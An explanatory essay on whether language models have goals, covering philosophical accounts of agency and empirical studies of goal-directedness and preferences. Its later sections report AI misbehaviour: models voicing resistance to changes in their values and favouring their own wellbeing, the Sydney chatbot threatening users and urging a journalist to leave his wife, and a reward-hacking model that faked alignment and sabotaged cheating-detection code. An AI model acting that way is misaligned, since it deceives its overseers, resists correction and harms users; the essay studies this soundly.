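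A system that aimed at easy predictions would always start with "Ticket", but imitation training penalises that choice. A model that gives "Ticket" a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on the first word, while one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 2.31. The higher probability doesn't make the second word easier to predict, because the forms are already written and half of them still contain names. Training reduces prediction error, but it doesn't produce a network that acts to reduce it. A developer could use RL to produce such a network, by having the model write its own forms and rewarding it for predictable ones.

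Sutton also argues that prediction provides no standard for a good action. In RL, the right action is the one that brings reward, but a model trained by prediction gets no signal about whether what it said in a conversation was the right thing to say. The imitation loss measures only how well the model predicts what a human would do, so at the fork it is the same whether road A leads to the town or into a swamp.

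Sutton adds that language models aren't surprised in any meaningful sense, because an unexpected reply doesn't change them. Patel objects that a model working on a mathematics problem can notice that its approach has failed and try another. Sutton is right that the parameters stay the same, but the unexpected result enters the history and so changes what the model does next.

Patel replies in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that imitation and RL are continuous. He describes imitation as RL with an episode one token long, in which the model guesses the next token and earns reward in proportion to how well it predicted the real one. If the model gets one point whenever its sampled guess matches the recording, the best policy at the fork is always to guess A, the more common choice. To recover ordinary imitation, the reward must be the logarithm of the probability that the model gave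 to the recorded token. The two methods can therefore share a formula, but a one-token episode can't give an action credit for what it makes possible later, and such credit is the main reason to think that RL produces goals.

Patel also argues that a predictor can be the starting point for an agent. He says evolution made animals that learn from reward and can also imitate, while AI developers first make an imitator and then use RL to turn it into a coherent agent with goals. This claim is about the later model and does not imply that the base model has goals. Sutton concedes that a system trained on mathematics can in some way be given the goal of finding a proof. He also calls the reward function arbitrary and gives the examples of winning for a chess program and nuts for a squirrel. On his view, a goal supplied by designers is still a goal. He and Patel disagree mostly about whether imitation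 is a good place to start, and much less about whether prediction alone provides a goal.

A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* suggests reading McCarthy's definition broadly, since an intelligent servant could achieve goals that aren't its own. On that reading, a base model could count as intelligent without having goals of its own.

### The character and the network

If accurate prediction isn't the model's goal, the aims in its text might belong to the people it portrays. A pseudonymous writer called janus proposed this in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. AI safety researchers had been expecting an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders or an oracle that answers questions. *Janus' Simulators* explains janus's argument that language models like GPT are instead simulators, which can simulate any of the three. On this view, a model can simulate a character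 with goals without having those goals itself, much as the laws of physics govern a hunting fox but don't hunt.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops the idea for base models. In their account, the simulator is the base model together with the sampling procedure and the interface. A character exists only while the simulator runs, and can appear to have beliefs and goals to the extent that the role-play is convincing. The simulator itself has no beliefs or goals, "not even simulated versions". A user who provokes a chatbot into making threats hasn't uncovered its true nature, because the chatbot is always playing a role.

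Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser who hasn't settled on a character. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. The chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without choosing an object at the start. When the player gives up, it names an object that fits all the answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object. Shanahan and colleagues describe a character in the same way, as a range of possibilities that narrows during the conversation.

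The model's own words do part of the narrowing. Imagine a text in which a ticket clerk quotes prices. Nine clerks in ten are honest and overcharge by mistake on 5% of quotes, while the tenth is dishonest and overcharges on half of them. A well-trained base model should make its clerk overcharge on the first quote with probability

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095.

If the network happens to sample an overcharge, the probability that the clerk is dishonest rises from 10% to 53%, and the probability of another overcharge rises to 29%. After a second overcharge, the probability of another is 46%. A few random samples have led the text to portray somebody who cheats customers fairly consistently, although the network had no leaning towards cheating.

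The character's aims are harder to dismiss when the model is connected to tools. In an ordinary chat, nothing physical happens when a character says "I'm cold, so I'll put on my coat". But if a developer connects the model to a temperature sensor and a robot body, and a program turns such sentences into movements, the robot fetches a real coat. If the coat isn't on its hook, the model will probably predict that the character looks for it elsewhere, so the robot searches the house. An outside observer would recognise getting warm as a goal because the robot changes its behaviour as needed to achieve it.

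Shanahan and colleagues accept that the difference between playing a part and acting for oneself starts to look moot once an agent can send email or use a bank account. Someone swindled by an agent that is only playing a part still loses money. But the difference still matters for predicting what the system will do next. If someone adds the line "She decided that the cold would do her good" to the robot's text, the likely continuation has it putting the coat back, and the same network works as well for the new aim as it did for the old one. A cold person doesn't usually stop wanting to be warm because of a sentence like that.

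RL may weaken the separation, and Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear whether their account still holds after RL. They cite experiments by Perez and others in which some forms of RL from human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation, though Shanahan and colleagues would still treat this as role-play. But if training continued until almost every text led to the same character with the same aims, and inserted sentences no longer changed that character, nothing the network did would distinguish a simulator with one role from a system that has that role's goals.

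### Goals from a history of learning

Philosophers who consider a system's past can still distinguish those two cases. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) argues that a system gets goals from a particular kind of learning. Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory, in which a bird's pecking at red pellets counts as an action because the bird has learned to peck when it is in an internal state that indicates red pellets. Butlin thinks this theory counts too many things as actions. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to output "panda" when it has an internal pattern that indicates pandas, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

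Butlin adds the condition that learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. An entity is an agent if and only if:

1. it responds to different inputs with different outputs, and learning is part of the reason why;
2. that learning draws on information about how its outputs affect its later inputs, and has the function of bringing more of a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole series of interactions.

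Q-learning, an RL method, shows how a system can meet the second condition. The system keeps an estimate Q of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After an action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(next) − Q(now),

where R is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, and Q(next) is the value of the best action in the new situation. Take a player who must pick up a key, which earns nothing, and then open a door, which earns one point. Once the door has a value of 1, picking up the key produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, with γ at 0.9. The value of the key therefore goes up, and the player comes to pick up keys because of what they lead to. An imitator given recordings of good players would pick up the key too, but only because the players did.

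This history matters to Butlin because it sets a standard of success. On a common view in the philosophy of biology, a heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for that effect. Learning preserves features for their effects in a similar way, so the function of AlexNet's panda pattern is to indicate pandas. A goal belongs to a whole system, and it arises when learning shapes the system's sequences of actions for the feedback they bring.

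| System | Agent, on Butlin's view? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | It hasn't learned its response |
| Atari player trained by Q-learning | Yes | It learned which actions lead to later reward |
| The same player with frozen parameters | Yes | Its actions still result from that learning |
| A network that copies the player's recorded moves | No | Its training was insensitive to what the moves achieved |
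| A planner given a complete model of its environment | No | It can look ahead, but it hasn't learned |
| A base model | No | Its outputs didn't affect its inputs during training |

Butlin's condition depends on whether the results of a system's actions determine what it learns, not on which loss function it uses. A system that repeatedly makes its own attempts and imitates the successful ones seems to meet the condition, even though it uses the imitation loss. A model that imitates another model's RL-trained reasoning fails the condition, even if it reasons equally well.

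Not every system trained on reward qualifies as an agent either. The learner at the fork, which came to take road B every time, was solving a bandit problem, in which a learner makes one choice, gets a reward and starts again in the same place. Butlin says that systems for such problems aren't generally agents, since their choices don't change the situations they meet. This makes it hard to classify language models trained on mathematics with reward, because the result depends on what counts as one output. If each token is an output, the early tokens of an answer affect later inputs, and the model can learn to write a useful intermediate step. If the whole answer is one output, as Samineni and colleagues' analysis suggests, the model makes a single choice from a very large set of possible answers and resembles a bandit learner. The difficulty doesn't arise when a model is trained to run commands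 and read the results, because its inputs then depend on its earlier outputs under either way of counting.

The frozen player and its copy show a drawback of tying goals to history. With enough training, the copy could behave the same as the original in every situation, and in principle the two files could contain identical numbers. No test on the systems themselves would then reveal which one had goals. Butlin accepts this, as he accepts that a perfect replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, wouldn't be an agent at first. But a distinction that makes no difference to a system's behaviour is of little use for predicting what it will do next. Butlin also says that his notion of a goal is minimal and doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that an RL system comes closer to acting for reasons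 if it uses a model of its environment to search ahead.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) also emphasises foresight, but it proposes that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways, rather than a history of reward. A base model can write "if I cancel this ticket, the passenger loses her seat". Whether that meets the definition depends on whether the network is modelling its own action or only predicting what a travel agent would say.

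A system presumably can't have a goal about seats or tickets unless some state inside it is about them. Goldstein and Levinstein, who ask whether language models have beliefs and desires, describe the challenge that a model receiving only text may not understand anything about the world outside. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière respond with another appeal to history. In their view, an internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for doing so. They argue that training on human preferences can give states this function, for instance when raters reward true answers, and that pretraining alone may do so in limited domains.

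A base model could then have states that are about flights without having any goal that concerns flights, just as a map can be about a town without having the goal of going there. RL on real bookings could add such a goal, because it would select those states for their effect on whether somebody gets a seat.

### Does a goal need a living body?

Drawing on animal behaviour, the psychologist Michael Tomasello describes agency as feedback control in work published in 2025. An agent has a goal, perceives how far the present situation is from it, and acts to close the gap. This description also fits a thermostat set to 20°C, which senses 18°C and turns on the heating. Requiring some choice of means would exclude the thermostat. If a closed valve stops the radiator from warming up, the thermostat can only keep the heating on. A robot that must keep itself charged can look for a free dock or put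 off a heavy job when another machine occupies its usual dock.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger would say that neither the thermostat nor the robot has goals of its own. Organisms continually make and repair their own parts, and he argues that this is how they can set goals for themselves. Somebody else gives an algorithm both its target and its surroundings, so he describes present AI as mimicry. The thermostat is an easy case for him, since it keeps working even if the house is freezing. The robot is harder, because it stops moving if it fails to charge. But people built it and replace its worn wheels, and after a month in a cupboard with a flat battery it can be recharged and resume where it left off, whereas an animal that runs out of energy begins to decay and can't be restarted.

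By Jaeger's condition, a base model, an RL-trained model and most of the homeostatic agents described earlier all lack goals of their own, since those agents learned to regulate needs that a programmer had chosen. The condition identifies a real difference, but it's less clear that having goals depends on it. A person on hunger strike pursues a goal that works against maintaining their own body. That goal might still derive from life indirectly, through upbringing and politics. But a machine's target also derives indirectly from living people, so Jaeger needs a further reason why the hunger striker's goal is their own and the machine's isn't.

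A body might matter even if it isn't alive. Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, argues that agents must be able to sense and change the world they inhabit, and so need a sense of embodiment. On her account, some AI models are already low-level agents, and an agent confined to a simple game can have only as much agency as that game allows. The charging robot meets this standard well. A model that exchanges text with an airline's computer can arguably sense and change its world too, but only in a limited way.

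*From reinforcement learning to agency* (Seifert, Sealander and colleagues, 2023) defines a self as anything that has preferences, regardless of its origin or material. A preference can be as simple as the set-point of a homeostatic loop. The paper ranks systems by the largest goal, in space and time, that they can represent and work towards. Its examples include groups of cells that no brain controls. When experimenters scrambled the faces of frog embryos, the eyes and jaws moved along paths that they never normally take and stopped at roughly the right places, producing largely normal frogs. The cells weren't following a fixed list of movements, because the usual movements would have left the face scrambled.

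Seifert and colleagues also arrange systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. A clock needs rewiring, a homeostatic circuit needs a new set-point, an animal can be trained, and a person may change course after hearing an argument. Language models fit this scale badly. A good argument in the prompt can change what a base model writes, much as it might sway a person, but the sentence "he was finally convinced" may work just as well with no argument at all. That words can easily steer a model therefore shows little about whether it has values that the words appealed to.

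### When behaviour is enough

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we take the intentional stance whenever we predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires and asking what it would rationally do. If this works reliably and no simpler method does as well, then on his view the thing really has beliefs and desires, whatever its history or material. Calling a thermostat an agent that wants the room warm adds nothing to a description of its switch. Hardly anybody could predict a strong chess program's moves from its code, but the prediction that it will avoid losing its queen is usually right.

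The intentional stance works for the characters in a base model's text. The easiest way to predict the next line of a story about a jealous lover is to ask what he wants. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) discusses the same situation with human players, in which Roberta plays a queen and Callum plays a bard. To predict what Callum will say next as the bard, Roberta has to attribute beliefs and desires to both characters. The paper still gives somebody with Dennett's views grounds to deny that the characters have minds, starting from how the players themselves would explain their predictions. Presumably Roberta would say that Callum is making up the bard, and she would expect the bard to fall silent when Callum goes home. She can predict more cases by attributing the mind to Callum than by attributing it to the bard.

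A base model has no counterpart to Callum. Treating the network as a being with its own plans predicts its output no better than "it will continue the text as people would", which covers the lover, the queen and a shopping list. By Dennett's test, then, some characters have goals while the text lasts, but the network has none. The result could change after RL. If one model works to make tests pass in thousands of unrelated programs, whatever the style of the instructions, then "it is trying to make the tests pass" predicts more than any description of its current character.

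*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* makes a related argument, which it calls almost tautological. It argues that today's models show little behaviour that looks like wanting and are also poor at long projects, so wanting and skill at long projects should increase together. This is plausible if "wanting" means continuing to steer towards a result despite obstacles, since long projects contain many of them. The argument doesn't settle whether the persistence belongs to the network or to a character it is writing. A base model trained on enough accounts of persistent engineers might finish a long project by writing what such an engineer would do.

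Persistence can also be more limited than it appears. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that models didn't work harder for outcomes they said they preferred, although telling them to try harder did change the quality of their work.

### Outputs that come back as inputs

The case against goals in a base model rests largely on the fact that its training text doesn't respond to it. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that this is a temporary feature of how developers train models. They treat a language model as an unusual active inference agent, since training already reduces the mismatch between the input it expects and the input it gets. Its outputs are actions because people publish them, follow the plans in them, feed them to other software and pick up ideas from them. The model lacks a fast way to perceive the effects. Pezzulo and colleagues regard a model's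 lack of contact with the world as a fundamental difference from organisms, while Kulveit and colleagues think this difference may mostly disappear.

They describe three ways in which the loop could close, each tighter than the one before:

- A model's published text enters the training data of the next model.
- Developers fine-tune a model on its conversations with users.
- A model updates continuously on its own outputs and on people's replies.

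Models' outputs already shape to some extent the data that models later learn from, since developers train on large amounts of text written by models and Cursor updates its autocomplete on data from its users. Kulveit and colleagues expect a tighter loop between output and training to make models more aware of themselves, much as a person watching dozens of security cameras could find out which figure on the screens was them by waving a hand. They also expect models to develop a drive to make the world match their predictions, even without a reward and without developers intending it.

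The fork example can show both this effect and a gap in the argument. Suppose a model trained on the travellers' choices advises everyone to take A, the road that most people take. Half the travellers follow the advice and the rest choose as before, so the share taking A rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85%. A new model trained on these records can reach an average loss of 0.42, down from 0.61. The first model's advice has made the travellers' choices easier to predict, but it has also lowered their chance of arriving from 62% to 56%.

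But no step of the training favoured the advice because of this effect. Each model was fitted to records that already existed, and training never compared the loss that follows from advising A with the loss that follows from advising B. As with the forms, the outputs lowered the error but weren't selected for doing so. In active inference, the same quantity governs both perception and action, so an agent does choose actions that make its sensations more predictable. Ordinary imitation training doesn't select outputs for their effect on later error, even when those outputs are added to the data.

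A predictor can influence its own future data, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, but it would develop a drive to do so only if its training process responded to that influence. For example, developers might release several models in different regions and keep whichever had the lowest loss on data later collected from its region. This would favour models whose advice made people more predictable, even if nobody intended it. Continuous updating could have a similar effect if the updates took into account how a model's earlier outputs affected its later prediction errors.

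Researchers can also use active inference to examine an individual system. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Karl Friston, propose three criteria for minimal agency in *Active Inference* (2026): the system acts on beliefs and desires, its actions are coherent given its model of the world, and one can trace what caused them. Whether a base model meets these criteria depends largely on whether its predictions about a character count as the model's own desires.

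### A base model books a flight

Suppose a developer takes a base model that has never been trained with rewards and gives it the start of a transcript in which a passenger asks a travel agent for a flight to Lisbon on Friday for under £200. Whenever the model writes a line in a certain format, a program sends it to a real airline and adds the airline's reply to the text. The model searches and finds a fare of £160, but when it tries to book, the airline replies that the flight is full. In most transcripts of this kind the agent would look again, so the model writes another search, finds a seat for £180 and books it, which charges the passenger's card. The model's parameters do not change during this process.

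| Account | Does anything besides the passenger have the goal of booking the flight? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton | No. Nothing makes one booking better than another for the model | A reward for getting the booking right |
| Shanahan and colleagues | The character plays at having it, and the network doesn't have it | Possibly RL |
| Butlin | No. The model never learned from what its outputs led to | Training on the results of its own bookings |
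| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Their account concerns whether its states are about flights, which pretraining might achieve | Training that selects states for their effects on real flights |
| Tomasello | The system compares results with a target and corrects itself, as feedback control requires | Showing that it can't adapt when its usual means fail |
| Jaeger | No. The goal is the passenger's | A system that makes and maintains itself |
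| Dennett | Yes, for as long as attributing it gives the best predictions | A simpler description that predicts equally well |
| Kulveit and colleagues | The booking is an action, but the model can't learn from its effects | Records of bookings returning as training data |

The booking changes the world, so Sutton's remark about prediction no longer describes what the system does, but his point about standards still applies. If the model had booked the wrong Friday, only the passenger's complaint would have marked this as a failure, and the complaint would have been more text for the model to continue. Patel would call the model a good starting point and use RL to make it an agent.

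Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the system. The £200 target and the record that the flight was full are in the transcript, and the developer supplies the program that contacts the airline. A feedback loop runs through the transcript, the program and the network together, so Tomasello's description and Dennett's test fit the combination much better than they fit the network alone. Butlin allows that a chatbot built on a base model could take instrumental actions if it predicted how a conversation would develop, judged the possible outcomes and chose its words accordingly. A developer could add those steps to the booking program without changing the network.

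Changing the transcript's first line would help show whether the goal belongs to the network or to the character. If the heading is "A comedy about the worst travel agent in London", a good base model will probably have the agent send the passenger to the wrong city, working around full flights just as skilfully to do so. Anyone who had attributed to the network a lasting goal of getting people to Lisbon would have wrongly predicted a ticket to Lisbon. An interpreter who follows Dennett can attribute a different goal to the character and keep predicting its behaviour from that. If a model trained by RL on thousands of bookings ignored the heading and still bought the right ticket, attributing the goal to the network would predict its behaviour better than attributing it to the character.

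## What goals show up in trained models

In the flight booking example, changing the first line of the transcript turned a competent travel agent into a comic one, so the goal of getting to Lisbon seemed to belong to the character. Researchers have looked for goals in real systems in a similar way, by proposing a goal and checking whether the system's behaviour fits it. They have also asked models which outcomes they prefer.

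### Predicting behaviour from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. A system's score depends on how much better we can predict its actions by assuming that it maximises some utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a value) than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. Someone who guesses at random gives each direction a probability of 0.5, so the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's move is −0.69. Someone who assumes the mouse wants the cheese predicts

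π(a) ∝ exp(β · U(a)),

where U is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and β stands for how reliably the mouse gets what it wants. The best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts the cheese 80% of the time and has an average of −0.50. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

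The same calculation for the fork, with arriving in the town as the goal, gives these scores:

| Policy | Takes B | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 0 |
| Copy of the travellers | 30% | 0.08 |
| RL with a penalty for leaving the human distribution | 76% | 0.14 |
| RL without a penalty | 100% | 0.69 |

The copy's score is misleading because MacDermott and colleagues count avoiding an outcome as just as goal-directed as seeking it. The copy arrives less often than a system that chooses by coin toss, so the best fit is a negative β, which describes a slight preference for not arriving. They mention that such scores could be given a minus sign.

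They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't influence. A model in pretraining can't influence which text comes next, so it scores zero for any goal about that text, which is consistent with Sutton's argument about prediction.

If nobody knows what a system might be aiming at, a program can search for the utility function that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. As they made the agent act at random more often, its goal-directedness score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal area, the score for the official goal fell because more policies could reach it by accident. The search still found a utility function that scored highly. It rewarded only the nearest goal squares, and it predicted the agent's path well because the agent always headed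 for them.

This method doesn't suit ordinary chat. Any fixed behaviour perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour, so MacDermott and colleagues say it wouldn't be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. The researcher has to choose some outcome beyond the text, and the result depends on that choice. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises their definition on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That conclusion seems too strong for the mouse, where cheese is an uncontroversial choice of outcome, but it is a fair warning for systems whose possible aims nobody has listed.

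### Using the abilities a model has

A weak chess player who badly wants to win will still lose to a bored grandmaster, so success at a task is a poor measure of how hard somebody is trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − result of random actions) / (result with full use of abilities − result of random actions).

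Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. If it made full use of its measuring skill, they would average 17 cm. The model gains 1.5 cm over random pairs out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. A less skilled model can still score 1 if it does as well as its skills allow.

To estimate those skills, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. In a simulated world of three to five blocks, a model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. If two blocks are 8 and 9 cm tall, one measurement of each puts them in the wrong order about one time in five. Averaging nine measurements of each reduces this to less than one time in a hundred. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height. Then they gave it larger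 tasks, such as building the tallest tower or two towers of nearly equal height, and simulated how well it would have done if it had estimated heights as accurately as in the first task.

Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in March and April 2025 fell short of what their abilities allowed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but lost this advantage when it also had to plan the arrangement.

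The models kept roughly the same ranking across the four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. In one test, a system prompt urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and one telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, its results stayed well below its estimated potential.

A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because the model may be balancing the stated goal against others. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have fine-tuned models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measurement. They tested only the goal given in the prompt, and their test models are old by 2026 standards. They also left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies.

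A 2026 successor, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues), examines the network's internals as well as its behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to move through grids to a marked square. It made more mistakes in larger and more maze-like grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

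The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time. A person who has played many games might do the same, and human text often describes keys as useful. The experiment can't show whether the habit came from text or from later training.

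Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map of the grid from the network's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the model and its goal. The model's moves broadly matched this map. This helps to distinguish a model that fails to reach its goal from one that has no goal, because a model that moves to where it mistakenly places the goal is still pursuing it.

A model's written plans are another, weaker clue to its goals. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans that models wrote while playing the board game Risk. Gemini mentioned the winning condition in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1%, Kimi in 1.4% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Turns with plans that mentioned it gained 5.2 territories on average, compared with 4.1 for the others. But Gemini mentioned it more often when it was close to winning, so a strong position may explain part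 of the difference. A model can also pursue a goal without mentioning it in every plan.

### Preferences that fit together

All these tests give the model a goal. To find out what models might value without one, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, a utility is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

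P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

The fit and the consistency of the models' preferences both improved as models became larger and more capable. A model contradicts itself if it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would contradict each other in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' answers did so in less than 1%. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results. In open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

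Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also showed stronger preferences against future changes to their values. The researchers conclude that value systems have already emerged in language models.

Consistency alone is weak evidence for that conclusion. A program that ranked the 500 outcomes by the length of their descriptions would also be consistent. The model must be using some fairly stable ranking, but that ranking could be a prediction of what a polite assistant would say.

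The exchange rates depend heavily on how the researchers calculate them. They fit the value of N lives with a curve of the form

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b,

with separate values of a and b for each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. With Δb = 0.5 and a = 1, one life in the favoured country is worth 1.6 in the other. With the same Δb and a = 0.2, it is worth 12. A model that pays little attention to numbers can therefore seem to have an extreme national bias when its preference between the countries is mild.

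Critics also object to the question, which describes each option as an observation about the world and asks which state of the world the model prefers. An observation can be good news because it is unexpected, so the answers may mix values with expectations. For example, people save lives every day, so a report that somebody saved a life might change a reader's picture of the world less than an unexpected gift of $30 would. The exchange rates reportedly move much closer to 1 when a model reasons before it chooses.

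*Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that the order of the options also strongly affected models' choices when they compared résumés or colours. The models favoured the first option when all the options were good, and later ones when they were worse. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and average the answers, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. That is reasonable if the model has no preference and is using the order to break a tie, but less so if the order has overridden a preference, because averaging then hides it.

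Researchers can infer a model's preferences from its decisions instead of asking about them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely various facts are and what it would decide, then work out how bad each outcome would have to be for that decision to make sense. Researchers can also test whether a model works harder when offered something that matches its stated preferences. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reported that models don't, and Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in detail in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*.

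They first repeated the preference measurements on seven models and found similar consistency. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. Next, the models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the work won, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged the work without knowing which kind of outcome each piece was written for.

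| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a disliked one | 51.2% |
| Added appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Zhou and Ackerman found that the prospect of a preferred outcome didn't reliably change the quality of any model's work on any task. The models could have done better, since an appeal to effort clearly improved their work. They also processed the information about the prize, because they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent preferences aren't evidence that preferred outcomes work as incentives. Their experiment is strong evidence against preferences influencing how well models work, but preferences could still affect behaviour in other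 ways. Earlier work by Slama and others, which they cite, found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and some of their refusals.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had more similar preferences, and they suspect overlapping pretraining text is the cause. But developers use similar methods after pretraining too, so the similarity doesn't show where the preferences came from.

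### Characters from the pretraining text

*The persona selection model*, published by Anthropic in 2026, proposes that a model learns to portray many characters during pretraining, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, asking what that character would do is the best way to predict an AI assistant's behaviour. Its goals would then come largely from human text, even if RL determined which character the model usually plays.

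Anthropic's researchers offer several kinds of evidence that a trained assistant is a character drawn from human data. Assistants sometimes write about human biology as if they had bodies themselves. Some of the internal patterns that represent a trait in fictional characters also appear when the assistant shows that trait. A model trained to do one bad thing often starts to do others, as if the training had changed the character it portrays. The researchers leave open whether the character explains all of the assistant's behaviour, or whether the network could also have aims of its own.

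Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, may have learned to behave badly by imitating human text. In February 2023, it told a journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened users who had revealed its instructions. According to outside accounts, its developers had used pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but no RL. If so, reward can't explain the behaviour, which brought the chatbot no obvious advantage and resembled that of the many jealous or wounded people in stories and online arguments. However, this is only one product, and the account of its training isn't well documented.

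### A goal that reward didn't specify

RL can also produce a goal that nobody chose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end, and the agents learned to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

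The agents still skilfully jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they had learned to pursue something that had always come with the reward. On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" predict the same movements, so a measure like MacDermott's would give both goals nearly the same score. Moving the coin makes their predictions differ, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions could help distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

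A second game from the same 2022 study resembles the experiment with the useless key. Agents used keys to open chests, and only the chests brought reward. Keys were scarce during training, so it always made sense to collect them. In new levels with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use.

An imitator could make the same mistake if it were trained only on recordings of people running right towards a coin. The ambiguity comes from the training situations, so the solution with either method is to vary them. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the CoinRun error much less common. A language model has been trained on text about what coins are for, so it might infer the intended goal more often than these agents, though it may also pick up associations from text that don't apply.

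### When cheating spreads

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. In reward hacking, an agent gets a high score without doing what the developers wanted. For example, a coding model might make its program exit with a success code before any tests run.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) examines how learning to cheat in training affects a model's other behaviour. The researchers gave a pretrained model extra documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it with RL on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to those cheats. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. It sometimes reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share its developers' aims, and cooperated with imaginary attackers. When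 asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts.

After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Preventing the cheating worked, and so did making the safety training more varied. The most informative remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the bad behaviour spread much less to other situations.

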